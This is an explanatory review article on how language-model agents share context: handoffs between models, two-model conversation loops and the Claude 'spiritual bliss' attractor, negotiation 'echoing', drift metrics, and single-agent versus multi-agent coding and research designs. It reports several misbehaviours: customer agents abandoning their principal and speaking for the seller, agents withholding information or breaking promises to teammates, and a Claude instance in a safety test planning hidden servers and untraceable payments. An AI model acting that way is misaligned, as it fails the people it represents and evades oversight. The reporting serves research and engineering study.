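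| What the new model received | Haiku to Opus: solved | Cost per task | Opus to Haiku: solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Haiku alone) | 60.7% | $0.40 | 54.6% | $0.41 |
| (Opus alone) | 79.2% | $0.72 | 75.8% | $0.85 |
| Whole log | 69.2% | $1.61 | 65.6% | $0.51 |
| Old model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 66.8% | $0.52 |
| Files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 60.9% | $0.59 |

With Haiku's whole log, Opus cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start and solved fewer bugs. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much as with a summary. Ganz and colleagues calculate that discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90 and solved 79.2% of the bugs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger Sol, passing on the whole log cost less than using Sol alone, but Sol still solved fewer bugs with Luna's log (67.5%) than with only the files (79.7%).

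A developer who upgrades a model during a project should probably keep the files and the user's requirements, and drop or summarise the rest of the log. A developer who moves to a cheaper model should probably keep the full log. However, the cheaper model often can't read the stronger one's thinking blocks, and in Choi and colleagues' experiment, removing the reasoning eliminated most of the small model's gain.

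### When an inherited log helps

A good predecessor's log gives a weaker model examples to follow as well as facts. Luna solved 81.0% of the bugs with Sol's log and 75.4% with only Sol's files. Without the log, the cheaper models needed 1.6 to 2 times as many steps as with a summary, probably because they had to rediscover what their predecessors had found.

Even a weaker model's log is useful when it contains information that takes work to find. On a set of difficult web searches, Sol continuing Luna's log recovered 96% of the quality difference between the two models. It needed about three fewer calls than when starting afresh, but cost more. In the split-instruction tasks of Laban and colleagues, switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the difference, while switching from Opus to Haiku recovered only 31%. The last requirement arrives at the end of those conversations, so only the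 second model can solve the complete problem.

In one case, a stronger model did better with a weaker model's log than with its own. On 20 sequences of physics problems, DeepSeek solved 44.9% with its own log and 52.7% with the small Qwen model's. It ran out of tokens before finishing an answer in 15% of sessions with its own log and 6% with Qwen's. Nearly all of the gain came from cases where DeepSeek's own log already contained an unfinished answer.

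## Two models in conversation with each other

Two models in conversation produce the simplest kind of shared log. They alternate, each has everything said so far in its input, and nobody else takes part after the opening prompt. Unlike a model that takes over a finished log, each model reads replies to its own messages, so a habit in its writing can return to it in the other's messages.

### CAMEL and the endless goodbye

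*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) had two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo work through tasks together. A person supplied an idea and two roles. For a stock-market trading bot, one copy played a stock trader who gave instructions, and the other played a Python programmer who carried them out. At each step, the trader received all the earlier instructions and solutions and wrote the next instruction. The programmer then received the same history plus the new instruction and wrote a solution.

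The researchers describe four ways in which these conversations went wrong. Sometimes the roles flipped, and the programmer gave instructions while the trader followed them. Sometimes the programmer just repeated the instruction, or promised to do something and never did it. In other conversations, the two thanked each other or said goodbye indefinitely. Some of these conversations included remarks about being stuck in a loop, but the loop continued.

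Much of the system prompt consists of countermeasures, such as telling the programmer "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" and requiring it to begin each answer with the word "Solution" and end by requesting the next instruction. When the task is done, the trader has to reply with an agreed code word, and the client stops the conversation. The client also stops it if the programmer gives an instruction, if the trader gives none for three rounds, or after 40 messages, a limit Li and colleagues set to control the cost.

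People who compared the two models' joint solutions with a single reply from the same model preferred the joint solutions in 76% of their votes and the single reply in 10%. However, GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed each conversation into a final answer before the comparison, which may account for some of the advantage.

The models probably keep exchanging goodbyes because the client calls the other model after every message, and companies train chat models to reply when called. Unlike a person, a model without a way to stop can't leave a finished conversation. It can only write another farewell, which the client delivers to the other model as a new message to answer.

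### Two copies of Claude with no task

Anthropic later ran a similar loop without giving the models a task. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes connecting two copies and giving them only prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Anthropic analysed the wording of 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

The conversations usually opened with greetings and questions about what it is like to be an AI. In 90 to 100% of them, the two copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence, then to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank space standing for silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system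 tends to reach from many starting points.

The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" and "dance" each appeared in at least 99% of transcripts. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. But the later stages were less uniform than the opening. The most common emoji appeared in about two thirds of the transcripts, and the folded-hands emoji, which often accompanied a closing "Namaste", appeared in 42.5%. The forum comment *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* gives a figure of about 100% for the entire progression, but Anthropic's figure of 90 to 100% covers only the turn to the topic of consciousness.

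The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. Claude began by planning hidden servers and untraceable payments, and ended with short lines about a gateless gate and a pathless path.

Anthropic also gave the two copies a way to end the conversation, which they used after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any spiritual language appeared. So the spiritual language, the most striking part of the pattern, appeared because the client kept calling the models after they would usually have stopped.

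### What newer Claude models do

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic reported results from the same kind of test for a series of models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with another copy of itself. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience instead, and half of Claude Haiku 4.5's were about the conversation itself.

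Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in the spiritual state, with celebratory emoji, infinity symbols and affirmations in capital letters. This ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and Opus 4.6 ended 57% that way. Mythos Preview usually remained coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the models talking in circles about being unable to end the conversation.

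In one example, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then tried to say goodbye. One sent a handshake emoji and said it would treat any further symbol as the last word. The other thanked it and said that this really was the last word, but the exchange went on. GPT-3.5 had the same problem in CAMEL three years earlier. Mythos Preview wrote far better, but it too kept replying because the client called it again after every farewell.

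Anthropic adds that all the models lacked direction without an outside goal. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but dropped it within a few turns.

### Why the conversations converge

One explanation is that agreement amplifies itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to having an image model copy a picture repeatedly, which turns a bias too small to notice in one copy into a caricature. Similarly, each model would respond slightly more warmly than its partner did. If every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the eighth would be about twice as effusive as the first, and the thirty-first about 17 times. This would explain why conversations that ended after about seven turns typically did not become spiritual, but not why the bias is towards spirituality in particular.

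The direction these conversations take could come from the character that a company trains into its model. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train Claude to behave this way, but the behaviour could still be a side effect of training for curiosity and warmth. The direction could instead come from the text that all large models learn from, which includes a great deal of spiritual writing and of fiction about machines becoming conscious.

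If the cause is character, the pattern should differ between models and change when a company changes its training. Anthropic's results fit this, since the spiritual ending disappeared within a few generations of Claude, but the company may also have changed the underlying text, so the results don't isolate the effect of character. If the cause is shared text, models from different companies should show the same pattern, and some do. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had models converse with themselves for 60 messages. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached the spiritual stages.

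The result for Sonnet 4.5 seems to contradict Anthropic's finding of no spiritual endings from that generation onward. Different prompts, conversation lengths and criteria may explain the disagreement. A pattern shared by several companies' models doesn't have to come from the text they were first trained on. It could also come from the similar methods the companies use to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or from training some models on the output of others.

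Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave eight models questionnaires with no conversation beforehand. All eight gave answers agreeing that the highest state of consciousness transcends the ego, so they already had a leaning that a conversation could amplify. But their answers described the world as less alive than people's answers typically do. The version of Llama 3.1 70B trained as an assistant also gave the world lower ratings for being alive than the original text predictor did. At least in Llama, then, assistant training reduced agreement with a belief that one might expect to underlie the spiritual language.

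In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. They converted each message into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and removed the part due to the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the messages tended to end up in a region of the vector space particular to that model. Repeated runs ended in similar places, as did conversations with neutral roles instead of supporter and opponent.

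Ko and Geiping's main score for how well these regions are separated is less convincing than the repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's messages, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the score exceeds 1 almost regardless of the data. Even two identical groups would score 2.

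When different models debated each other, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion, which also dominated half of its conversations with itself in Anthropic's test. The habit looks like a trained trait, because it appears in both policy debate and idle chat, and much more in Haiku than in other Claude models.

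The evidence fits a combination of these explanations. Feedback between the two models would explain why so many conversations end in something extreme and repetitive, and training would determine whether that is spiritual language, single emoji or talk about the conversation. To separate the effect of the assistant's character from that of text prediction, researchers could give the same text predictor several kinds of assistant training and let each version talk to itself. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama only on a questionnaire. To test whether the models amplify each other, researchers could rewrite one model's messages in plain language before delivering them and see whether the other still became more effusive.

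Lopez-Sola and colleagues sent models requests from safety tests after the models had finished talking to each other. The models gave more safe responses than they did without a prior conversation, and the responses were safest after conversations that had reached the spiritual state.

### When the customer talks like the hotel

Companies want agents to bargain with each other on behalf of customers and businesses. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) tested this at the software company Salesforce. They define echoing as a failure in which an agent abandons its assigned identity and takes on its partner's, in its language or decisions.

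In one setting, a customer agent had to book a king-size hotel room with Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. Its instructions gave it a point for every dollar it saved. The hotel agent earned points for profit and for selling extras. Each agent could read the other's messages but not its instructions, tool results or reasoning. Two other settings involved buying a car and ordering industrial supplies. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three sellers and ran more than 2,500 conversations in all.

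In one conversation, a hotel agent offered late checkout and asked whether to proceed. The customer agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, replied that it had saved the offer and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". In another, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was supposed to buy supplies, but when the seller couldn't find battery cells in its catalogue, o3 wrote a formal proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

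Echoing rates differed widely between models. The table shows them for the three commercial settings, by the model behind the customer agent.

| Customer model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the setting |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| GPT-4o | 17% for supplies, 25% for hotels, 58% for cars |
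| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting |

Results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also varied by about 43 percentage points depending on the setting. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge which conversations contained echoing, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91% of 150 cases. Other models flagged echoing more often. On the same sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46%. The researchers conclude that the echoing rates they report may be too low. But the human reviewers rejected about 13% of the cases that GPT-4o flagged and found few that it had missed, so GPT-4o's count is probably close to the reviewers' count.

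A company that checks only whether its agents close deals would not notice echoing. About 93% of all the conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those. A customer agent that speaks for the hotel can still book a room, though perhaps on worse terms for the customer.

### When echoing begins, and why

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that an agent's attention to its instructions may decay as the conversation grows. However, the conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the typical failure came near the end, when the two agents were often confirming a deal. In one published example, the hotel agent confirms a booking and the customer agent replies with its own confirmation, written as if it were the hotel. Because the conversation gets longer as the negotiation advances, the experiment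 can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the negotiation's stage. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least often, but when they did, it was usually around the third or fourth turn.

The researchers attribute this to companies training chat models to serve customers and very rarely to act as customers. The role labels in the log probably reinforce the effect, since a customer agent's own messages carry the label "assistant", which the model learned to associate with serving customers.

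Most echoing came from customer agents talking like sellers, whereas simple imitation should produce about as much echoing in each direction. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the researchers chose sellers that rarely echoed and tested only three of them.

In a medical setting, most models showed no echoing, which Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute to the clear authority of a doctor over a patient. However, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose to 30%. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the patient, interpreted its own blood sugar readings for the doctor, as one would expect from a model trained to give expert help.

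### Which fixes helped

Reasoning before each message reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, the models seldom checked whether a message suited their role.

More explicit instructions had a modest effect. The strongest version told the customer agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in at least about two thirds of conversations.

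The most effective fix was to have the agent fill in a form with two fields for each message. The agent stated its role in the first field, then wrote its message in the second, and the software passed only the second field to the other agent. This reduced echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models. The researchers did not test it on the Gemini models, which had some of the highest rates, because those models did not support using tools and forms together. The 9% therefore can't be compared directly with the averages for all models.

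Another kind of reminder made things worse. Every few turns, the software added a note about the agent's identity to the end of the agent's last message in the log, and the agent began copying the note into the messages it sent. One customer agent assured the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, then ended the message with a heading about reasserting its identity and the line "You are a customer agent." Models tend to use their earlier replies as templates, so they copy reminders inserted into those replies. The form instead puts the statement of the role immediately before the message, where the partner doesn't see it.

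### Measuring drift in a loop

Each study so far looked for one known problem. A more general measure would show when any loop of this kind starts to behave differently. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index that combines 12 aspects of an agent's behaviour. It projects from 847 simulated workflows that drift cuts task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, but it did not measure this in deployed agents.

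*Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) analyses real transcripts in units of three consecutive messages: the message a participant receives (*S*), its reply (*A*) and the next message it receives (*S′*). The first measure, closure, checks whether the message one side sent matches the message the other side received, so it could reveal that software had dropped or shortened a message on the way. In the transcripts used, the sent and received messages were identical by construction, so closure could not be tested on a real fault.

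The second measure, conditional contribution, shows how much a reply helps to predict what comes back:

*ε* = 1 − *H*(*S′* | *S*, *A*) / *H*(*S′* | *S*)

*H* is entropy, or uncertainty, measured in bits. The denominator is the uncertainty about the next message when only the previous one is known, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains when the reply is known too. If the previous message leaves two kinds of next message equally likely, the denominator is 1 bit. If knowing the reply lowers the uncertainty to 0.8 bits, *ε* is 0.2. The researchers sorted messages into two to four groups by similarity so they could calculate *ε*.

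Hafez and colleagues' data included eight 25-turn conversations between two models, as well as conversations between people and models. When they swapped replies for others from the same conversations but kept the surrounding messages, *ε* fell by 87 to 92%. The measure therefore depends on which reply goes with which messages, as it should. It also needs no standard of correct behaviour, whereas Dongre and colleagues measured drift by comparing a model with GPT-4.1. But Hafez and colleagues had no conversations with a known moment of drift, and they don't claim to have a working detector.

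The measure would probably miss some of the failures in this section. When two models keep sending each other the same emoji, the next message is certain, so the denominator of *ε* is zero and *ε* is undefined. When a customer agent starts to speak for the hotel and the hotel agent accepts this, each message may still follow closely from the one before, so *ε* could stay the same even though no agent represents the customer any more.

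## Full transcript or short brief: how software agents share work

When two models talked to each other, each had the whole conversation in its input. A team of agents writing a program or researching a question produces far more text, and developers use two main designs for sharing it. In a group chat, every agent reads every message. In the other design, a lead agent divides the work among subagents and gives each a written brief, and each returns a short result.

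### A group chat with a manager

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a free software library for building teams of agents. In its group chat, a component called the manager repeatedly selects the next speaker, collects that agent's reply and broadcasts it to all the others. A language model makes the selection, so the agents speak in no fixed order. In a pilot study on 12 tasks, the team succeeded more often and needed fewer model calls when the prompt framed the selection as role-play.

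A member of the chat can also be a person or a program that runs code. Members can talk privately to other agents before replying, and the group then sees only the reply. So an agent that reads every message in the group may still lack information that other members have.

### A lead agent with subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the other design, which Claude's Research feature uses. The lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its log, because the software cuts off logs longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once. Each has its own log, searches the web independently and returns its findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to start more subagents. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

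The lead agent waits while the subagents work. It can't redirect them, and they can't coordinate with each other, so the result depends almost entirely on the brief. According to Anthropic, a brief needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. At first, the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025.

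Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic added rules to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

### One small program, built both ways

Suppose a user has a file of expenses and wants a program that prints each month's total in dollars, ignoring refunds. One agent, the reader, writes a function that reads the file. Another, the printer, writes a function that adds up the amounts and prints the totals.

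In a group chat, the reader agent goes first. It opens the file, writes its function and tells the group that it stores amounts in whole cents, a common way to avoid rounding errors. The printer agent has this message in its log, so it divides the amounts by 100 before printing. Its log also contains the user's own words about refunds.

With a lead agent, the two agents work at the same time from separate briefs. The lead agent asks the first for a function that returns the date and amount of every entry in the file, and the second for a function that takes a list of dates and amounts and prints monthly totals in dollars. The first agent again stores amounts in cents, but the second assumes dollars, tests its function on invented amounts such as 12.50 and finds that it works. Both report success. The finished program lists a $12.50 lunch as $1,250.00, and it counts refunds because the lead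 agent didn't mention them in either brief.

| Information | Group chat: printer | Lead agent | Subagent: reader | Subagent: printer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | yes | yes | no | no |
| Amounts are in cents | yes | only if the reader reports it | yes | no |
| The reader's failed first attempt | yes, if the reader posted it | no | yes | no |
| The reader's private reasoning | no | no | yes | no |

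Each subagent did what its brief asked. Better briefs would have specified the unit and how to treat refunds, but the lead agent would have had to think of the unit before any code existed. It could also catch the unit mistake afterwards by running the whole program on the real file, where a $1,250 lunch is easy to spot, though a few refunds in a monthly total are much harder to notice.

In the group chat, one agent's unchecked claim can also mislead another. Suppose the agent reading the file looks at only the first 50 lines and announces that the file contains no refunds. A testing agent that joins later reads this claim before it starts and may not check it. A tester that received only the request, the program and the file would have to check the file for refunds.

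### The dispute of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an argument against dividing work among agents. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) proposes two principles. The first is to share full traces, the complete record of what an agent did, instead of individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

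In the post's example, subagents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The one building the background misunderstands its brief and makes scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros., and another makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. Giving both of them the user's request would not be enough, because the lead agent's understanding of the task also comes from earlier conversation and tool calls. Even with the full history, two subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may still clash.

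Yan also describes coding tools from 2024 in which a large model explained an edit in words and a small model rewrote the file accordingly. The small model often misread the explanation because of slight ambiguities. By 2025, a single model usually decided on the edit and made it.

Cognition therefore recommended using one agent with one continuous log. For very long tasks, it suggested adding a second model to condense the history into key details, events and decisions, though Yan admits this is hard to get right. The post contains no measurements.

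It names AutoGen as an example of the wrong approach, which is a little odd because agents in AutoGen's group chat speak one at a time and read each other's messages. This makes the group chat closer to both principles than parallel subagents are. The Flappy Bird example is an argument against briefs and simultaneous work.

The next day Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. In one example, the user asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

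The improvement came with much higher token use. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used almost four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says teams work mainly because "they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores.

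That makes the 90.2% hard to interpret. Anthropic gives no result for a single agent that used as many tokens as the team, so the gain could come from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work. In 2025 a single agent may have had no good way to use that many tokens, because its log would have exceeded the 200,000-token limit. Four subagents with separate logs could read up to 800,000 tokens between them. This advantage is smaller now that one model can handle a million tokens.

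### Finding facts and writing code

The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest, because they were describing different work. When agents look up the boards of several companies, each search is independent, and the lead agent only has to list the results. When agents build a game, the size of the bird determines how wide the gaps between the pipes should be, so one agent's work depends on another's.

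Both posts acknowledge this. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that teams are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context. Yan approved of the subagents in Claude Code, which at the time answered questions and usually wrote no code. The main agent's log included their answers but not the searches behind them.

Later experiments support the distinction. *CooperBench* (2026) had two agents add different features to the same code. In one task, both had to change the process that saves images, one to make images editable and the other to add backups. Pairs running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features. The agents could message each other but did not always do what they had promised.

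*When to Use Subagents* (2026) compared several ways of dividing work on four benchmarks. On the two for programming and command-line work, ordinary team methods consistently did worse than a single agent. On research and everyday tasks, the best scores came from a method that divides a task only where its parts are loosely connected. Coding tasks had fewer points where they could be divided this way.

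There is at least one exception. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents worked on the same software bug in parallel and recorded what they learned in a shared context. When one reached a dead end, the others could avoid it. Using Gemini 3 Flash, four agents solved 66.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55.3% for the best competing system. Two agents still beat that system by 8.5 points at the same cost of 24 cents per bug. But the two-agent version apparently submitted two solutions per bug, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

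The agents were also all trying to fix the same bug by different routes, so their code didn't have to fit together, unlike the code for different parts of a game. Sharing information helped them, as Cognition would have predicted, even though they worked in parallel.

### What the two companies have said since

Ten months later, in April 2026, Cognition was running teams itself. Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that groups of agents all writing code in parallel had still found little practical use. In the teams that worked, one agent wrote the code and others contributed ideas or criticism.

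One of the helpers reviews Devin's changes before a person sees them. It finds two bugs per set of changes on average, and about 58% of those are severe. Cognition found that the review works best when the reviewer has none of the coding agent's history, which seems to contradict the principle of sharing full traces. Yan explains that a coding agent may have accumulated hours of commands, errors and abandoned ideas, while the reviewer starts with a short log and examines the changes more thoroughly. The reviewer can also question a bad instruction from the user that the coding agent followed. The coding agent, which knows what the user wanted, then decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on.

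The post gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the history, but an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues also favoured a separate checker. One agent wrote code and another judged whether it was safe. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, the team's F1 score for identifying unsafe code was 8% higher than a single agent's with GPT-4, and 35% higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. F1 falls when a checker misses unsafe code or raises false alarms.

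Cognition's second helper is a strong model that a cheaper one can call for advice. It receives a copy of the cheaper model's whole log, since the cheaper model may fail to pick out the parts that matter. This worked well between two leading models, Claude and GPT, but less well with Cognition's own SWE-1.5, which was poor at detecting when it needed help. So the adviser does best with the full history, because it has to understand how the work got stuck, while the reviewer does best with none, because it has to judge the result independently.

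For larger projects, a manager copy of Devin now assigns parts of the work to other copies. Yan reports that managers gave overly detailed orders about code they had little context on, and wrote as if the other copies had the same information they did. Copies that discovered something relevant to the rest of the team did not pass it on unless Cognition specifically prompted them to. The copies also presumably write code at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of having a single writer. Yan answers that the manager keeps their decisions consistent, but the post gives no data on how often it succeeds.

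Anthropic has moved towards sharing more. *Building effective human-agent teams* (June 2026) is about agents that work alongside many people in a company's chat channels, and it recommends making channels, documents and meeting notes open to all agents within a few fixed security boundaries. An agent that can read a meeting's notes will not propose a project that the team postponed in that meeting. The agents search this material when they need it, so nobody has to put all of it into every log. Like Cognition, Anthropic recommends having one agent do a task and another check it.

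### What goes wrong in teams

To catalogue how teams of agents fail, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven systems that worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Human experts read about 150 traces and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. They refined the definitions until independent annotators largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). The researchers then checked a language model's labels against the experts' and used the model to label the full collection.

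| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task description | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
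| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the work (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Four of these are directly about context: lost history, restarted conversations, ignored input and withheld information. In a typical case of withholding, a supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads in the documentation that the username should be a phone number but doesn't tell the supervisor. It uses the email address anyway, and the login fails.

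Together the four make up just under 8% of the failures, but Cognition's theory could explain more than that, because the labels describe what went wrong without giving the cause. An agent can repeat a step because it has lost part of its history, as Claude Code did, or because it copies an earlier command. An agent may disobey the task description because the brief left something out. In the expenses example, an annotator who saw a program that counts refunds could reasonably choose "disobeying the task description", although the cause was missing context.

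The shares also depend on the systems Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in those systems shared a coordinator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, three of the failures (lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps) don't arise in the same form. Ignored input occurs in both settings, and agents with private contexts are more prone to distort the scope of a task and to fail to ask about unclear points. A developer who replaces a group chat with briefs therefore reduces some failures but makes others more likely.

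The catalogue also does not show whether a team performs worse than a single agent, because every trace came from a team. Single agents can make some of the same mistakes, such as repeating steps, stopping too early or failing to check their work.

### One agent and a team on the same budget

Testing whether dividing the work helps requires giving a single agent and a team the same resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared them on questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or outperformed several kinds of team in three model families: Qwen3, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Gemini 2.5.

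The theoretical argument for this result uses the data processing inequality. If *X* is everything the first agent knows, *Y* is the message it sends, and the second agent produces *Z* from *Y* alone, then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is the amount of information one variable carries about another. The second agent's work can't reflect anything about *X* that the message left out, just as the printer could not deduce from its brief that the amounts were in cents. The inequality limits what information is available, but it doesn't guarantee that a single agent uses all of its information well, and the experiments with long logs showed that models often don't.

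Systems that use the same number of reasoning tokens can also differ in cost. According to *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), an earlier comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), matched the average number of reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per trial. Within that budget, single agents took 7.2 turns and teams with a central coordinator took 27.7. The newer study instead caps the total tokens a team writes on each task, including messages between agents. Neither method counts the tokens agents read, which account for much of the cost.

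Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared the total cost of a single agent and a team, counting input, cached input and output at list prices. The single agent was Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team was the same agent with an extra sentence in its prompt allowing it to use subagents. It used them in every run, typically starting seven to ten. The subagents worked on the same files as the main agent but kept their own logs.

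The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds an existing program and can run the original to compare results. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the finished code passes.

| | NL2Repo: single | NL2Repo: team | ProgramBench: single | ProgramBench: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
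| Final score | 67.7 | 70.6 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| Average time (minutes) | 26.6 | 19.3 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Average cost | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| Score after spending $3 | 67.1 | 31.5 | 67.6 | 0.0 |

The team scored slightly higher than the single agent on both benchmarks but cost more than three times as much. With two newer models, it led on ProgramBench by 1.5 points (GPT-6 Sol) and 4.7 points (GPT-6.1 Sol), and a single task accounted for 2.5 of the 4.7. These differences are small, since two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. With a cheaper model for the subagents, the team did worse than the single agent and still cost more.

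The last row of the table is a little unfair to the team, which might have started fewer subagents if it had been told that it would be judged after $3. But on NL2Repo the single agent also led at higher budgets, and on both benchmarks the team took the lead only after spending about four times what the single agent spent on average.

Even within programming, the team's advantage depended on the kind of task. NL2Repo tests each part of a library separately, and after five minutes the team scored 47.2 and the single agent 16.9. ProgramBench tests the program as a whole, so nothing counts until one file connects all the parts. The team's main agent typically wrote that file after 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent.

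### Why subagents sometimes help

Teams did better on difficult programs. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.4 alone and 8.8 points more with subagents. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the single agent stopped before it had checked enough. They read 17 of its runs, and in every one it stopped right after one of its own checks passed. When it rebuilt a database tool called skeema, for example, its tests never connected to a database.

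They then gave the single agent a short instruction to try every part of the original program before writing its own and to check each recorded behaviour before finishing. This raised its average score by 6.7 points, about three quarters of the team's gain, and its cost by 50%, compared with 275% for the team. However, a few tasks with very large gains raise that average. The median gain was 1.3 points with the instruction and 4.9 with subagents, so on a typical task the instruction recovered much less of the team's gain.

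With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average gain from subagents on these 16 tasks was only 2.8 points. The researchers think newer models need subagents less because they check more of their own work. This trend is uncertain, however, because the median gain on the ten hard tasks in the random sample grew from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Subagents also start with an empty log. To test whether the empty log matters, Lyu and colleagues kept agents working on three hard tasks, telling them to continue whenever they stopped. After 8 to 12 hours, they continued from the single agent's code in two ways. One agent resumed the same conversation, which the software condensed as needed. The other had its log cleared every three hours and had to continue from the files.

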